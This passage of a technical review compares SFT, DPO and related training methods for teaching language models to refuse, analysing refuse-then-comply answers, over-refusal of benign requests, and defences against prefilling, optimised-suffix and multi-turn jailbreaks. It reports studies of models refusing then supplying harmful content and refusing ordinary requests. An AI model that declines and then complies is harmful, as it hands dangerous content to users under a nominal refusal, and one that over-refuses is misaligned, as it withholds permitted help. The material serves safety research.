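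DPO's results varied by model. InternVL3-8B refused only slightly more after DPO, so its low rate of mixed answers is weak evidence about the method. In InternVL3-2B, DPO nearly tripled refusals, from 125 to 364, while mixed answers rose only from 16 to 19, a much cleaner result than SFT's. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DPO raised refusals almost as much as SFT did but produced more mixed answers, 217 against 159. Adding an instruction to refuse if the image lacked evidence removed this difference, with rates of 13.7% for DPO and 14.9% for SFT.

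The degree to which training changed the model may matter more than the training method. Suresh and colleagues tested 12 trained models, each with and without the added instruction. In the 14 tests where the model refused more than 80% of questions, between 12.6% and 33.2% of answers were mixed. In the other ten, the range was 1.0% to 7.9%. A model that refuses almost everything also refuses the questions it is most inclined to answer, and it may go on to guess at those. Comparing SFT and DPO at equal refusal rates would help separate the effect of the method from the effect of how far training changed the model.

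A refusal rate alone would have hidden the problem almost entirely. With the added instruction, InternVL3-2B gave 277 mixed answers after SFT, but only three of its 900 answers had "attempted answer" as their main label, so the judge must have counted at least 274 of the mixed answers as refusals.

The mixed label is broader than refuse-then-comply because it doesn't record which part came first, so it also covers answers that guess and then withdraw the guess. The questions were also harmless, so safety training didn't discourage the models from guessing after they declined. And if some of the training answers declined and then guessed, SFT would have trained the models to do the same.

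*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) compares SFT and DPO on five models that handle Arabic. Two people labelled 300 answers. Among the answers to harmful prompts, 44 contained no effective refusal: 25 were harmful, nine were "mixed or leaky" refusals, six were confused and four redirected the user to something safe.

The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how often refusals leaked. They are consistent with a sample of 150 answers to harmful prompts, 115 of which had at least the wording of a refusal. The other 35 did not, and the difference between 35 and 44 matches the nine leaky refusals. If this reconstruction is right, about 8% of the refusals leaked (95% interval 4% to 14%). The sample was stratified, so this isn't the rate for any particular model. Zbib and colleagues also don't separate the nine answers by training method, the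 comparison that would matter most here.

### Getting a model to refuse at all

In the Manacá project, Menezes and colleagues tried DPO three times, but it never produced a model that opened with a refusal. The models therefore couldn't show the refuse-then-comply failure, which requires an initial refusal.

| DPO attempt | Starting model | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First generation | From the harmful part of an existing Portuguese dataset | No improvement |
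| 2, first round | First generation | Good refusals against the model's own harmful answers | Margin of 0.006; 56% of training pairs ranked correctly |
| 2, second round | First generation | As in the first round | Margin of 1.03; nearly all training pairs ranked correctly; 0 of 16 unseen requests refused |
| 3 | Second generation | About 28,400 pairs made by others, plus a second public dataset | No useful change in safety |

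Only the second round of attempt 2 looked successful during training. It used twice the learning rate of the first round and ran for 153 steps instead of 24. But the model's freely written answers did not change, even on four prompts from its training set.

The training log helps explain why. Of the margin of 1.03, the chosen refusals contributed 0.85 and the rejected answers 0.18. If these figures include the factor $\beta = 0.1$, a typical refusal gained 8.5 nats and became about 4,900 times more probable, so likelihood displacement was not the problem. But if the refusal was 20 tokens long and the gain was spread evenly, each token would gain only about 0.43 nats. A first token with a probability of 0.02 would then rise to only 0.03, and the model would still begin almost every answer by complying. If the first token had received 3.9 of the 8.5 nats, its probability would have reached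 0.98.

SFT changed how the model began its responses to harmful requests. After SFT on the mixture of refusals and other examples, the second-generation model refused 97.2% of 218 unseen harmful requests (95% interval 94.1% to 98.7%), up from about 1–3%. It also refused 9.2% of 184 requests that it should have answered. The safest of four other Portuguese models refused 70.6% of the harmful requests and the same 9.2% of the acceptable ones.

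This is a strong result for SFT, but the comparison with DPO was not matched. The first two DPO attempts used an older model, and the third used preference pairs made by other people, so the chosen responses differed from the refusals in the SFT data. DPO also produced no refusals in 16 answers, so its failure was not refuse-then-comply, and its post-refusal harm rate is undefined. The SFT model's rate is unknown because the heuristic that counted its refusals didn't check what followed them.

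A model that doesn't refuse can also have a reported refusal rate of 100%. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse in Hausa, a West African language. They ran SFT, then DPO, using either 3,000 human-corrected examples or those plus 7,000 uncorrected machine translations. They tested each version on 500 harmful and 200 benign prompts, with Gemini as the judge.

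| Version | Reported refusal of harmful prompts | False refusals of benign prompts | Language quality on harmful prompts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100% | 9.6% | 0.02 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 100% | 40.5% | 0.24 |
| SFT then DPO, 3,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.02 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 0.35 |
| SFT then DPO, 10,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.04 |

Taken at face value, the results show that DPO cut false refusals from 40.5% to 11% without making the model less safe. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that a model learns to refuse fluently from SFT and learns when to refuse from DPO.

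The sample answers don't support the second half of that conclusion. The judge marked each answer to a harmful prompt as safe or unsafe, and an answer could count as safe because it contained nothing usable. None of the three models refused a prompt asking how to steal from a shop. The untrained model described the shop, one DPO version invented some history for the brand, and the other repeated itself incoherently. On a second harmful prompt, one DPO version gave nearly the same text as the untrained model. The judge rated 94% to 95% of the DPO versions' answers to harmful prompts as low quality.

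The DPO versions resembled the untrained model on nearly every measure. With 3,000 examples, for instance, the helpfulness score on benign prompts was 0.255 after DPO and 0.256 before any training. Either DPO undid most of what SFT had taught, or the SFT changes were missing from the tested models. The results don't show which happened, but neither would mean that DPO had taught the model when to refuse.

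The false refusal rates are also inconsistent with the helpfulness scores. The judge labelled each answer to a benign prompt as helpful, partial or refused, and the helpfulness score gives partial answers half a point. If 11% of answers were refusals, the other 89% must have earned at least half a point each, for a score of at least 0.445. The published score is 0.255, and the other four versions show the same inconsistency. The false refusal rates must therefore come from some other rule or an incomplete set of labels, so the fall from 40.5% to 11% is weak evidence.

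### Refusing too much

It is well documented that SFT on refusals alone teaches a model to refuse nearly everything. Zbib and colleagues trained five models this way as a diagnostic and tested them on 10,823 benign prompts. After only ten training steps, three of the five refused at least 96% of the prompts. By step 100, all five refused between 93.7% and 100%.

Adding ordinary helpful answers to the training data reduces refusals of acceptable requests. With the best mixtures Zbib and colleagues found, the models refused about 90% to 93% of harmful prompts and 14% to 23% of benign ones. Menezes and colleagues varied only the share of general examples, from 10% to 60%. The model refused 32.4% of acceptable requests with the smallest share, 5.9% with a share of 50%, and 11.8% with a share of 60%. It refused every harmful request with shares up to 30%, and between 87.5% and 93.8% with larger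 shares. Each mixture was tested on only 16 harmful and 34 acceptable requests, so the last few differences amount to one or two answers.

A decisive experiment comparing SFT with DPO would need examples of helpful responses in the training data for every copy of the model. Otherwise the SFT copies might refuse everything, and the comparison would mostly measure that over-refusal.

Zbib and colleagues also ran DPO after SFT, the usual order. In half of their preference pairs, a refusal was chosen over a harmful answer. In the version below, the other half had benign prompts, with a helpful answer chosen over a refusal.

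| Model | Harmful prompts refused: SFT | Then DPO | Benign prompts refused: SFT | Then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 92.3% | 88.1% | 16.5% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.8% | 96.2% | 22.0% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.8% | 86.1% | 22.6% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.4% | 89.5% | 18.6% | 13.7% |

Training on the same kind of pairs made three models refuse less and one refuse more. The fifth model, Fanar, has no directly comparable measurement. The automatic refusal labels agreed with the final human labels 88.7% of the time, so some of the smaller changes could reflect scoring errors. Still, the table does not support the idea that DPO reliably strengthens or reliably weakens refusals after SFT.

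Results can also vary greatly between runs of one method. Two DPO runs on Llama that differed in the order of the examples in the data file produced models that refused 29.5% and 74.8% of benign prompts. Zbib and colleagues warn against attributing the gap to the order, because the training software reshuffled the examples anyway. If DPO runs can differ this much for incidental reasons, a comparison based on one run per method could easily be wrong.

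### Learning where to stop

Code completion offers a cleaner comparison, though only as an analogy. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) trained models to fill a gap in a program. The chosen response was the developer's original code, and the rejected response was a plausible but wrong version from a stronger model. SFT used only the 100,000 chosen responses, while DPO and ORPO also used the rejected ones.

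Erfanian and colleagues ran something close to the decisive experiment, but with code instead of refusals. A completion should stop at the end of the gap it fills, much as a refusal should stop before any harmful content. To find out how often the models continued past the gap, they scored each completion as written and again after cutting it to the number of lines in the correct answer. The table gives the share of exact matches on their main test.

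| Qwen2.5-Coder | Scoring | Before training | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | As written | 45.9% | 58.7% | 13.3% | 59.7% |
| 3B | Cut to length | 52.0% | 59.2% | 16.9% | 59.9% |
| 7B | As written | 42.9% | 61.7% | 24.2% | 62.4% |
| 7B | Cut to length | 48.8% | 61.8% | 25.8% | 62.4% |

Truncating responses barely changed the scores of the SFT and ORPO models, so those models had learned to stop. It improved the scores of the DPO models and the original models. The original models already continued past the point where they should have stopped, so DPO's main failure here was not correcting this behaviour.

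DPO scored 37 to 45 points below SFT on this test. Erfanian and colleagues attribute DPO's poor results to text that runs past the gap, but cutting the extra lines recovered less than four of those points. Most of DPO's completions were wrong even within the gap.

Exact matches understate how much extra text the DPO models wrote, because cutting the end off a wrong answer doesn't make it right. After cutting, the 7B DPO model's similarity to the correct code rose from 0.36 to 0.62, while the original model's rose from 0.63 to 0.77, so the DPO model's extra text was evidently substantial.

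The structure of the pairs may explain why DPO didn't teach the model to stop. Each pair has a correct line and a nearly identical wrong line that end at the same place. DPO raises the probability of the stop token after the correct line and lowers it after the wrong one, and if the network represents the two lines similarly, these changes largely cancel. This follows from the gradient, but Erfanian and colleagues did not test it. The cancellation should be weaker in the usual safety pair, where one stop token follows a refusal and the other follows a harmful answer.

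ORPO used the same rejected responses and learned to stop as well as SFT did, so rejected responses alone did not cause the problem. The supervised term in ORPO's loss probably helped it learn to stop. Developers can therefore combine contrast with direct training on the right ending. However, a supervised term does not guarantee clean refusals, since ORPO produced some of the highest rates of mixed answers on the image questions. The training answers may explain the difference, because every chosen response in the code data ended exactly where the model should stop.

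### SFT copies the shape of its data

SFT can teach a model to stop in the wrong place as effectively as in the right one. The chosen responses in the code data were usually a single line, and the 3B model learned to be brief even when a longer answer was needed. Its exact-match rate on multi-line gaps in Python programs fell from 27.1% to 11.0%. The 7B model improved on the same test, from 16.1% to 22.9%, and Erfanian and colleagues suggest that a larger model has the capacity to learn the new pattern without losing the old one.

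SFT's advantage on refusals therefore depends on what follows the refusal in the training answers. The model learns to copy that pattern, whether the answers end after giving a reason or go on to offer part of what the user asked for. Published fine-tuning research confirms that supervised data alone can teach a model to refuse and then comply.

The Hausa study contains an apparent example from ordinary safety training. Asked about stealing from a shop, the model trained with SFT on all 10,000 examples said that the user could not do so, then continued with "However" and began suggesting ways to get the goods. Lemofouet and colleagues describe these suggestions as inadvertent workarounds. The quotation ends before any detail, so they may have been harmless. The judge passed every answer it scored from that model, so if this answer was among the 500 scored, it counted as a successful refusal.

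One such answer can't establish a rate, but it is more informative alongside other results. In the image results, supervised training alone made mixed answers common in three models. The fine-tuned coding model refused and then complied on 75% of requests. SFT leaves out rejected responses, but that alone does not prevent the pattern.

Flawed refusals could even do more damage under SFT than under DPO. SFT's training signal persists while DPO's fades, which helps SFT teach a proper ending. But if a training answer declines and then includes [harmful instructions], SFT would also teach that harmful ending more thoroughly than DPO would.

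## Training changes that test the explanation

The usual refusal data give a model little or no training in what to write once a refusal has begun to turn into compliance. If that gap causes refuse-then-comply answers, filling it should make them rarer. Researchers have tried several ways to do this, mostly as defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts or other interventions meant to get harmful content out of a model trained to refuse. A successful defence is only partial evidence about the cause, however, because a model that learns to break off harmful passages will produce less harmful content whatever made it start them.

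### Refusing at any point in the answer

In ordinary safety data, refusals come at the start of the answer, and models copy this. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 800 jailbreak prompts. Refusal wording appeared within the first five tokens of 441 answers and later in only two.

The paper's remedy, Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), uses a harmful answer $y^-$ as context for a refusal $y^+$:

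$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DeRTa}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, y^-_{<k}) + \sum_{t=1}^{|y^-|} \log \pi_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, y^-_{<t})\right].$$

The first term trains the model to write a full refusal after a harmful fragment of random length, which may be zero. The second trains it to write the word "sorry" at every position in the harmful answer.

DeRTa uses harmful tokens only as context, so the model gets no training in writing them. It is trained to write "sorry" at each position, which indirectly lowers the probability of the next harmful token. DPO lowers that probability directly, but its loss has no term for what the model should write instead after "Sure. First,".

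The researchers trained the base Llama-3-70B model on 60,000 helpful examples and 3,000 harmful requests, then manually judged its answers to six kinds of jailbreak. One of these, CodeAttack, hides the harmful request in a code-completion task.

| Training | Harm rate, mean of six jailbreaks | Harm rate, CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT on refusals | 70.6% | 86.0% |
| Full refusal after a harmful fragment | 47.3% | 88.0% |
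| "Sorry" at every position | 14.6% | 28.0% |
| Both (DeRTa) | 8.8% | 21.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the "sorry" term, which trains the model at every position instead of once per example. This fits the explanation that the failures come from too little training late in the answer.

DeRTa also did better than DPO on all six jailbreaks, although both methods used the same safety data. DPO lowered the harm rate for most of them but not for CodeAttack. Showing the model harmful answers as rejected responses was therefore less effective than explicitly training it to switch to refusal.

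The training change also increased over-refusal, raising the share of acceptable XSTest requests that the model refused from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data lowered that share to 18.0%, but the mean harm rate rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The test used the remaining XSTest examples, so the correction may work less well on other kinds of borderline requests. General ability barely changed, with an average score of 81.4 on three benchmarks, compared with 81.9 for ordinary SFT.

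One check used conditions close to the refuse-then-comply failure. The researchers started each answer with a refusal that was already turning towards compliance, then let the DeRTa-trained model finish it. The model stayed safe on every request. Its training fragments came from harmful answers, so it had apparently generalised to harmful turns that follow a refusal. But the published result covers only the DeRTa-trained model, and a model with ordinary safety training might have passed too. The aligned models that Qi and colleagues tested gave no harmful answers after a supplied refusal opening, although those openings did not include a turn towards compliance.

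### Separate terms for the refusal and the harmful answer

DeRTa adds training at new positions. Zhao and colleagues also changed how strongly the loss pushes on each answer. To keep the push towards the refusal from fading as it does in DPO, their Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR) gives each answer its own term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, y^-_{<k}) + \frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

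The first term uses SFT to train the model to refuse after a harmful opening of random length. The second, negative preference optimisation, lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to the reference model and does not use the refusal.

In the earlier numerical example, DPO's gradient weight fell from 0.50 to about 0.05 for both answers. Under DOOR, the same changes would cut the multiplier on the harmful answer from 1 to 0.14, but the multiplier on the refusal would stay at 1.

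Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with each method, mixing in ordinary helpful examples to preserve its abilities. In their main test, called prefilling, the tester supplies the first words of a harmful answer and the model continues. They also tested optimised suffixes, strings of text that a search algorithm adds to the request, and conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns. HellaSwag tests everyday reasoning.

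| Training | Harm: prefilling | Harm: optimised suffix | Harm: several turns | HellaSwag accuracy | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 57.7% | 40.9% |
| SFT with harmful openings | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 56.4% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 56.4% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 56.5% | 40.7% |
| DOOR with token weights | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 57.3% | 44.0% |

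DOOR resisted prefilling attacks much better than DPO did. SFT has the same refusal term as DOOR but doesn't separately suppress harmful answers, and the success rate of prefilling attacks was only 1.6 percentage points higher with SFT than with DOOR. Most of DOOR's advantage over DPO on this test therefore came from direct training on refusals, including refusals after harmful text. Suppressing harmful answers helped more against optimised suffixes.

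It is harder to tell whether the constant multiplier matters. Zhao and colleagues found that adding harmful openings to DPO's own training data made the trained model much more robust to prefilling, so the data may account for part of the difference between DPO and SFT. They also found that DPO had made a refusal after a harmful opening less probable than it was in the original model. A fading push would leave that probability too low but wouldn't reduce it, so likelihood displacement, or interference from training on other text, must have contributed.

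The over-refusal rates for DOOR and its weighted version are 40.7% and 44.0%, respectively, on both Llama-3-8B and the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. The match may be a coincidence, but a copying error seems at least as likely, so these figures may be unreliable. On Gemma, DPO reduced capability the most, lowering HellaSwag accuracy from 53.6% to 47.8%, compared with 50.4% for DOOR.

### Weighting parts of an answer

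The weighted version of DOOR multiplies the loss on each refusal token by

$$w_t = \left(p^*_t \,/\, p^{\text{ref}}_t\right)^{1/\tau}.$$

Here $p^*_t$ is the probability that an ideally safe model would give the token, $p^{\text{ref}}_t$ is the reference model's probability for it, and $\tau$ controls how much the weights vary. In practice, a DPO-trained model can replace the ideal one. With $\tau = 5$, a token gets a weight of 2 if its probability under the DPO-trained model is 32 times its probability under the reference model. Words such as "cannot" after a harmful opening receive high weights. The improvement on prefilling, from 5.5% to 3.4%, suggests that tokens which turn an answer back towards refusal should get extra weight, and that even a DPO-trained model can help identify them.

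*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) applies weights within preference training itself. It weights a model's reasoning and its final answer differently, and reports better resistance to a range of jailbreaks. A simple form of weighting would multiply each token's change in log-probability, $\delta_k$, by a weight $w_k$ before adding it to the margin:

$$m_w = \beta\left[\sum_k w_k\,\delta_k(y^+) - \sum_k w_k\,\delta_k(y^-)\right].$$

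Giving opening tokens less weight could reduce saturation. In the earlier example, the margin of 2.99 came entirely from tokens in the openings. If those tokens had a weight of 0.2 and later tokens a weight of 1, the same changes would produce a margin of 0.60, and the gradient weight would be 0.35 instead of 0.05. A weak stop token would then receive about seven times as much gradient as before.

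Weights can only amplify terms already in the loss, so if no training pair contains harmful content after a refusal, no choice of weights will train the model against it. Splitting an answer into reasoning and final answer also leaves the refusal opening and the text after it in the same part. To test the saturation account directly, a developer would have to weight the text after the refusal opening separately and count how often it turned harmful.

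### Recovering from an interrupted refusal

Lyu and colleagues add the missing context to the training data. Each example begins with part of a refusal, followed by a 50-token fragment of a harmful answer, and the model must then write the refusal from its beginning. In the running example, this adds a loss term for what comes after the refusal and "To do it,". Neither SFT nor DPO on the usual data had such a term.

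The method looks for the interruption from which the current model is least likely to recover. For each request, it tries 32 random points in the refusal and scores the resulting text $\tau$ by

$$\Phi_\theta(\tau) = \frac{1}{T}\log \pi_\theta(\text{next } T \text{ harmful tokens} \mid \tau) - \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{1}{|r|}\log \pi_\theta(r \mid \tau).$$

The first part measures how readily the model would continue the harmful passage. The second measures how readily it would restart a refusal, using the most likely of four short openings in the set $\mathcal{R}$. Training uses the highest-scoring interruption and an equal share of ordinary helpful examples.

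Lyu and colleagues compared this with two other kinds of supervised training on the same 256 harmful requests, starting from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives failure rates on new requests, with harmful fragments of two lengths.

| Refusals in training followed | Interrupted refusal, 50 tokens | Interrupted refusal, 100 tokens | Harmful opening, 50 tokens | Harmful opening, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
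| The request alone | 80.4% | 85.8% | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| A harmful opening | 22.3% | 34.3% | 9.0% | 20.9% |
| An interrupted refusal | 3.4% | 5.9% | 11.0% | 21.2% |

More training on plain refusals left the model highly vulnerable to both tests. Training at the point where the failure occurs nearly eliminated it, and two other models showed the same pattern. With 50-token fragments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed after an interrupted refusal 2.5% of the time with this training, compared with 23.7% when trained on harmful openings. For Gemma-2-9B, the rates were 2.1% and 17.0%.

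The ability to recover from harmful text evidently also carries over, though incompletely, from the start of an answer to the middle of a refusal. A model trained only on harmful openings failed on 22.3% of interrupted refusals, achieving about three quarters of the improvement from matched training. This weakens the claim that a model can't learn about harmful content after a refusal from data in which such content appears only at the start.

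The 3.4% figure may understate the failure rate because the phrase-matching rule used to calculate it passes any continuation that contains a refusal phrase. The rule can't detect when the model restarts its refusal and then complies again, which matters because the method trains the model to restart refusals.

Lyu and colleagues also compared their model with the original Llama-2-7B-Chat on four standard jailbreak methods. The harm rate fell from 34.5% to 2.5% on optimised suffixes. On the other three methods it started at 7.5%, 5.5% and 0.5%, and ended at 1.0% or less. They scored these answers with HarmBench's own evaluation, which makes the results stronger evidence that the recoveries hold. But the comparison doesn't include the other two kinds of training, so it can't establish that the interrupted refusals caused the improvement. Lyu and colleagues also don't report over-refusal or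 capability scores. A developer would need to check over-refusal first, because DeRTa's rose to 64% on XSTest.

In all these tests someone else had put the harmful text into the answer, whereas in a spontaneous refuse-then-comply answer the model itself switches from refusing to complying. The loss for training on interrupted refusals has no term for that switch, because the harmful fragment is treated as context. Suppose a model switches after 30% of its refusals and then gives usable harmful content 80% of the time, so that its post-refusal harm rate is 24%. If training cuts the 80% to 3% but leaves the 30% unchanged, the harm rate falls to about 1%, yet the model abandons its refusals as often as before. The training would be well worth doing, but its success wouldn't explain why the model switched.

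### Supervising the complete refusal

Tian and colleagues worked on the turn itself. Having counted how often a fine-tuned coding model's refusals turned harmful, they concluded that protecting the first words alone was not enough. Their method, SafeHold, adds two terms to the loss whenever someone fine-tunes the model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + 0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}}.$$

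Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the loss on the submitted data, which may be entirely harmful. The anchor term is the KL divergence between the current and original models at the first position of the answer. The path term is the average loss over the tokens of a fixed two-sentence refusal. Both terms use the same eight harmful prompts throughout training.

To find out which part mattered, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples, using different combinations of terms. The harm rates below are averages over three benchmarks of harmful coding requests. HumanEval is a benchmark of ordinary programming tasks.

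| Safety terms during fine-tuning | Harm rate | Acceptable requests refused | HumanEval tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.0% | 4.3% | 42.0% |
| None | 95.1% | 59.0% | 38.2% |
| Anchor only | 71.9% | 13.6% | 36.7% |
| Anchor and first refusal token | 61.7% | 4.9% | 41.7% |
| Complete refusal only | 43.3% | 5.8% | 40.7% |
| Anchor and complete refusal | 23.1% | 2.7% | 48.4% |

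Extending supervision from the first refusal token to the whole refusal cut the harm rate from 61.7% to 23.1% and did not appear to increase over-refusal or reduce programming ability. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of the later refusal tokens, because the prompts, the anchor and the number of updates were the same.

The size of the effect is less certain, because each configuration ran with a single random seed and the result depends heavily on the weight of the path term. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the harm rate is 48.5% when that weight is 0.5 and 37.6% when it is 2.0. Full supervision still beats first-token supervision, but by 13 percentage points at 0.5 and 24 at 2.0, instead of 39. The over-refusal column also has an odd entry, in which models that complied with 95% of harmful coding requests supposedly refused 59% of acceptable general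 ones. The "before fine-tuning" row is therefore a safer baseline for that measure.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a refusal's opening from that of its ending. The supervised text begins "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and its first token is "I", which could start any answer. The improvement might come from the next few words, which make the answer a refusal, rather than from anything after them. Supervising only the first sentence would help distinguish these possibilities.

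The complete-refusal loss also doesn't include a stop token. It trains the model to keep refusing for two sentences but not to end the answer there, so it can't test whether a weak stop token causes the failure. Tian and colleagues' judge did score harmful content that came after a refusal, so the overall harm rate is sound. But they didn't repeat their count of refuse-then-comply answers after adding the defence, so some or all of the fall in the harm rate could come from requests that the model would otherwise have answered outright.

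### Penalising the model's own answers

All the remedies with measured results so far add supervised loss terms that use refusals and harmful text chosen by researchers. Their results show that training directly on later tokens helps, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that supervised losses inherently affect only the opening of a response. The results provide much less evidence about whether contrast with rejected responses causes the failure.

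On-policy training tests the explanation without inserted text. The model writes its own answers, a grader gives each one a reward $R$, and training makes above-average answers more likely. In its simplest form, training moves the weights along

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})\right],$$

where $b$ is the average reward for that prompt. If the model tends to refuse and then comply, its samples will include such answers, in its own words and with its own way of making the turn.

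Suppose 100 sampled answers all begin with the same refusal, after which 70 stop and 30 supply the harmful content. A grader that reads to the end gives each safe answer a reward of 1 and each harmful one a reward of 0, so $b$ is 0.7. Each safe answer then has a multiplier of 0.3 and each harmful one a multiplier of −0.7. On the shared opening, these add up to 70 × 0.3 − 30 × 0.7 = 0, so training doesn't change the opening. Where the answers diverge, it raises the probability of the stop token and lowers the probability of the turn to compliance and everything after it. A preference pair whose rejected response begins with the same refusal has the same effect, but this method doesn't require anyone to write the pair.

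Suppose a model gives 100 answers that all open with a refusal, and 30 of them go on to provide harmful content. If the grader reads only the first sentence, every answer gets a reward of 1. Each answer's multiplier, its reward minus the average, is then zero, so the failure persists however long training lasts. If the grader also gives higher rewards to detailed answers, the 30 harmful ones may score above average. A developer could test this explanation by training two copies of a model on the same prompts, one with a grader that reads only the opening and one with a grader that reads the whole answer. A lower post-refusal harm rate in the second copy would be direct evidence that grading the text after the refusal matters.

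On-policy training is weaker against rare failures because the model learns only from its own samples. If 1% of answers to a prompt refuse and then comply, a batch of 64 samples has a 47% chance of containing at least one such answer. Training on interrupted refusals avoids this problem because every example includes the rare context.

OpenAI grades whole answers in safe-completion training, which it introduced with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a change from deciding whether to refuse a request to judging whether the output is safe. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. An answer that declines and then supplies harmful instructions should have a safety score near zero, so its reward should also be near zero, however helpful it is. OpenAI reports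 that the method made models safer, particularly on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and made the remaining failures less severe. These results cover all kinds of answers, so they don't establish that refuse-then-comply answers became rarer.

The product also gives a low reward to a bare refusal, which helps the user very little. Training on this reward can therefore encourage the model to keep writing after it declines, perhaps with general safety information or a legitimate alternative. That is often the better answer, but it removes the simplest protection, which is to stop after refusing. The model's safety after a refusal then depends on how reliably the grader distinguishes general safety information from the first usable step of harmful instructions.
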